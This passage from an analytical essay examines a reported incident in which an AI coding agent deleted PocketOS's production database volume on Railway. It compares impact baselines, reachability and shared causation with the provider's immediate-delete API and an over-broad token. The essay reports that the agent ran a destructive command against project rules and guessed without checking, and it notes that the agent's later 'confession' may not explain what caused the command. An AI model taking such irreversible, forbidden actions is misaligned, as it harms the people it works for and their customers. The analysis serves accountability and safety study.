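PocketOS lost at least two options. The restoration let it use its current booking data again, but it had permanently lost the chance to supply the rental firms with their records for Saturday morning. The rental firms and their drivers also suffered losses, but a judge should list these separately because the agent was acting for PocketOS.

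| Baseline | Use the current booking data | Supply the records for Saturday's pickups |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Loss until the restoration | Loss, though this baseline shows one after any normal Saturday too |
| Inaction (either version) | Loss until the restoration | Loss on Saturday |
| Stepwise inaction | Loss until the restoration, charged to the delete command | Loss on Saturday, charged to the delete command |
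| Competent delegate | Loss until the restoration | Loss on Saturday |

The baselines agree unusually well because nothing else was threatening the database. If the agent had been idle, the credentials would still not have matched, but the rental firms would have had their records. A competent person would have asked about the mismatch or looked for a fix that destroyed nothing. Crane says the project's rules also told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked.

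The date of the comparison matters more here than the choice of baseline. A judge who looked only after the restoration would find no loss under the last three baselines, because the data was back and the chance to supply Saturday's records would have passed by then anyway. Adding up the loss over time, as with option-days, avoids this mistake.

A single figure for reachability can also include the delay. If the restoration took 50 hours and γ is 0.99 per hour, the reachability of the data just after the deletion was about 0.61, assuming Railway was certain to succeed. If the whole recovery had taken 30 minutes, reachability would have been 0.995. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane connected, so most of the delay came before they connected.

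#### The agent and the provider

All four baselines keep Railway's system unchanged because it was in place before the agent started, so a judge using any of them attributes the whole outage to the agent. To find out what Railway's design contributed, the judge has to keep the agent's command the same and change the system that received it.

| | Railway deletes at once | Railway waits 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
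| **Agent sends the command** | Outage of about two days | At most an outage until somebody cancels the deletion |
| **Agent doesn't send it** | No outage | No outage |

The right-hand column describes a design that Railway already had. Abdelwahab explains that anyone who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while the API that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. A person who made the agent's mistake through the dashboard could probably have undone it.

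The agent's command and the immediate deletion were both necessary for an outage of that length. Each caused the loss, as when two agents delete two backups, and their shares don't have to add up to 100%. The token was a third necessary condition. Crane had created it to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of access clear, though he notes that tokens limited to one project were available.

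The agent's fault depends on what it could have found out before acting. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent that had read this warning would have expected the deletion to be permanent. The offsite copies reduce the loss, but they don't make the decision more careful.

PocketOS was also lucky in the kind of command the agent chose. In a later thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a user called docrocket-mad asked for the same recovery after losing data through a command inside the database. According to the accepted answer, Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume but couldn't reverse a command inside the database unless the customer had made backups.

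Many reports quote the agent's written "confession", admitting that it had guessed and hadn't checked. The model wrote it afterwards, in answer to Crane's question, and a plausible explanation may not describe what led to the command. The record of what the agent read and did beforehand is much better evidence. Crane has that record, since he later went through the session log and the project rules on screen for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*.

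#### What a judge would still need

Published accounts leave several facts unclear:

- **The task.** They don't give the full instruction or everything the agent read before it sent the command.
- **The timing.** Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and quotes a reply from him, but he also complains that Cooper hadn't responded in public 30 hours later. It is unclear when anyone at Railway first looked for the offsite copies.
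- **The weekend's bookings.** PocketOS ran on the old backup until the restoration. The accounts don't explain how it combined the bookings made in that time with the recovered data.
- **The chance of recovery.** Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the time of the ABC News report. A customer who attracted less attention might have waited longer.
- **The pickups.** Crane describes emergency manual work at every rental firm, but gives no number of drivers who were delayed or left without a car.

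The number of failed pickups matters most for the size of the loss, because restoring the database couldn't bring those back.
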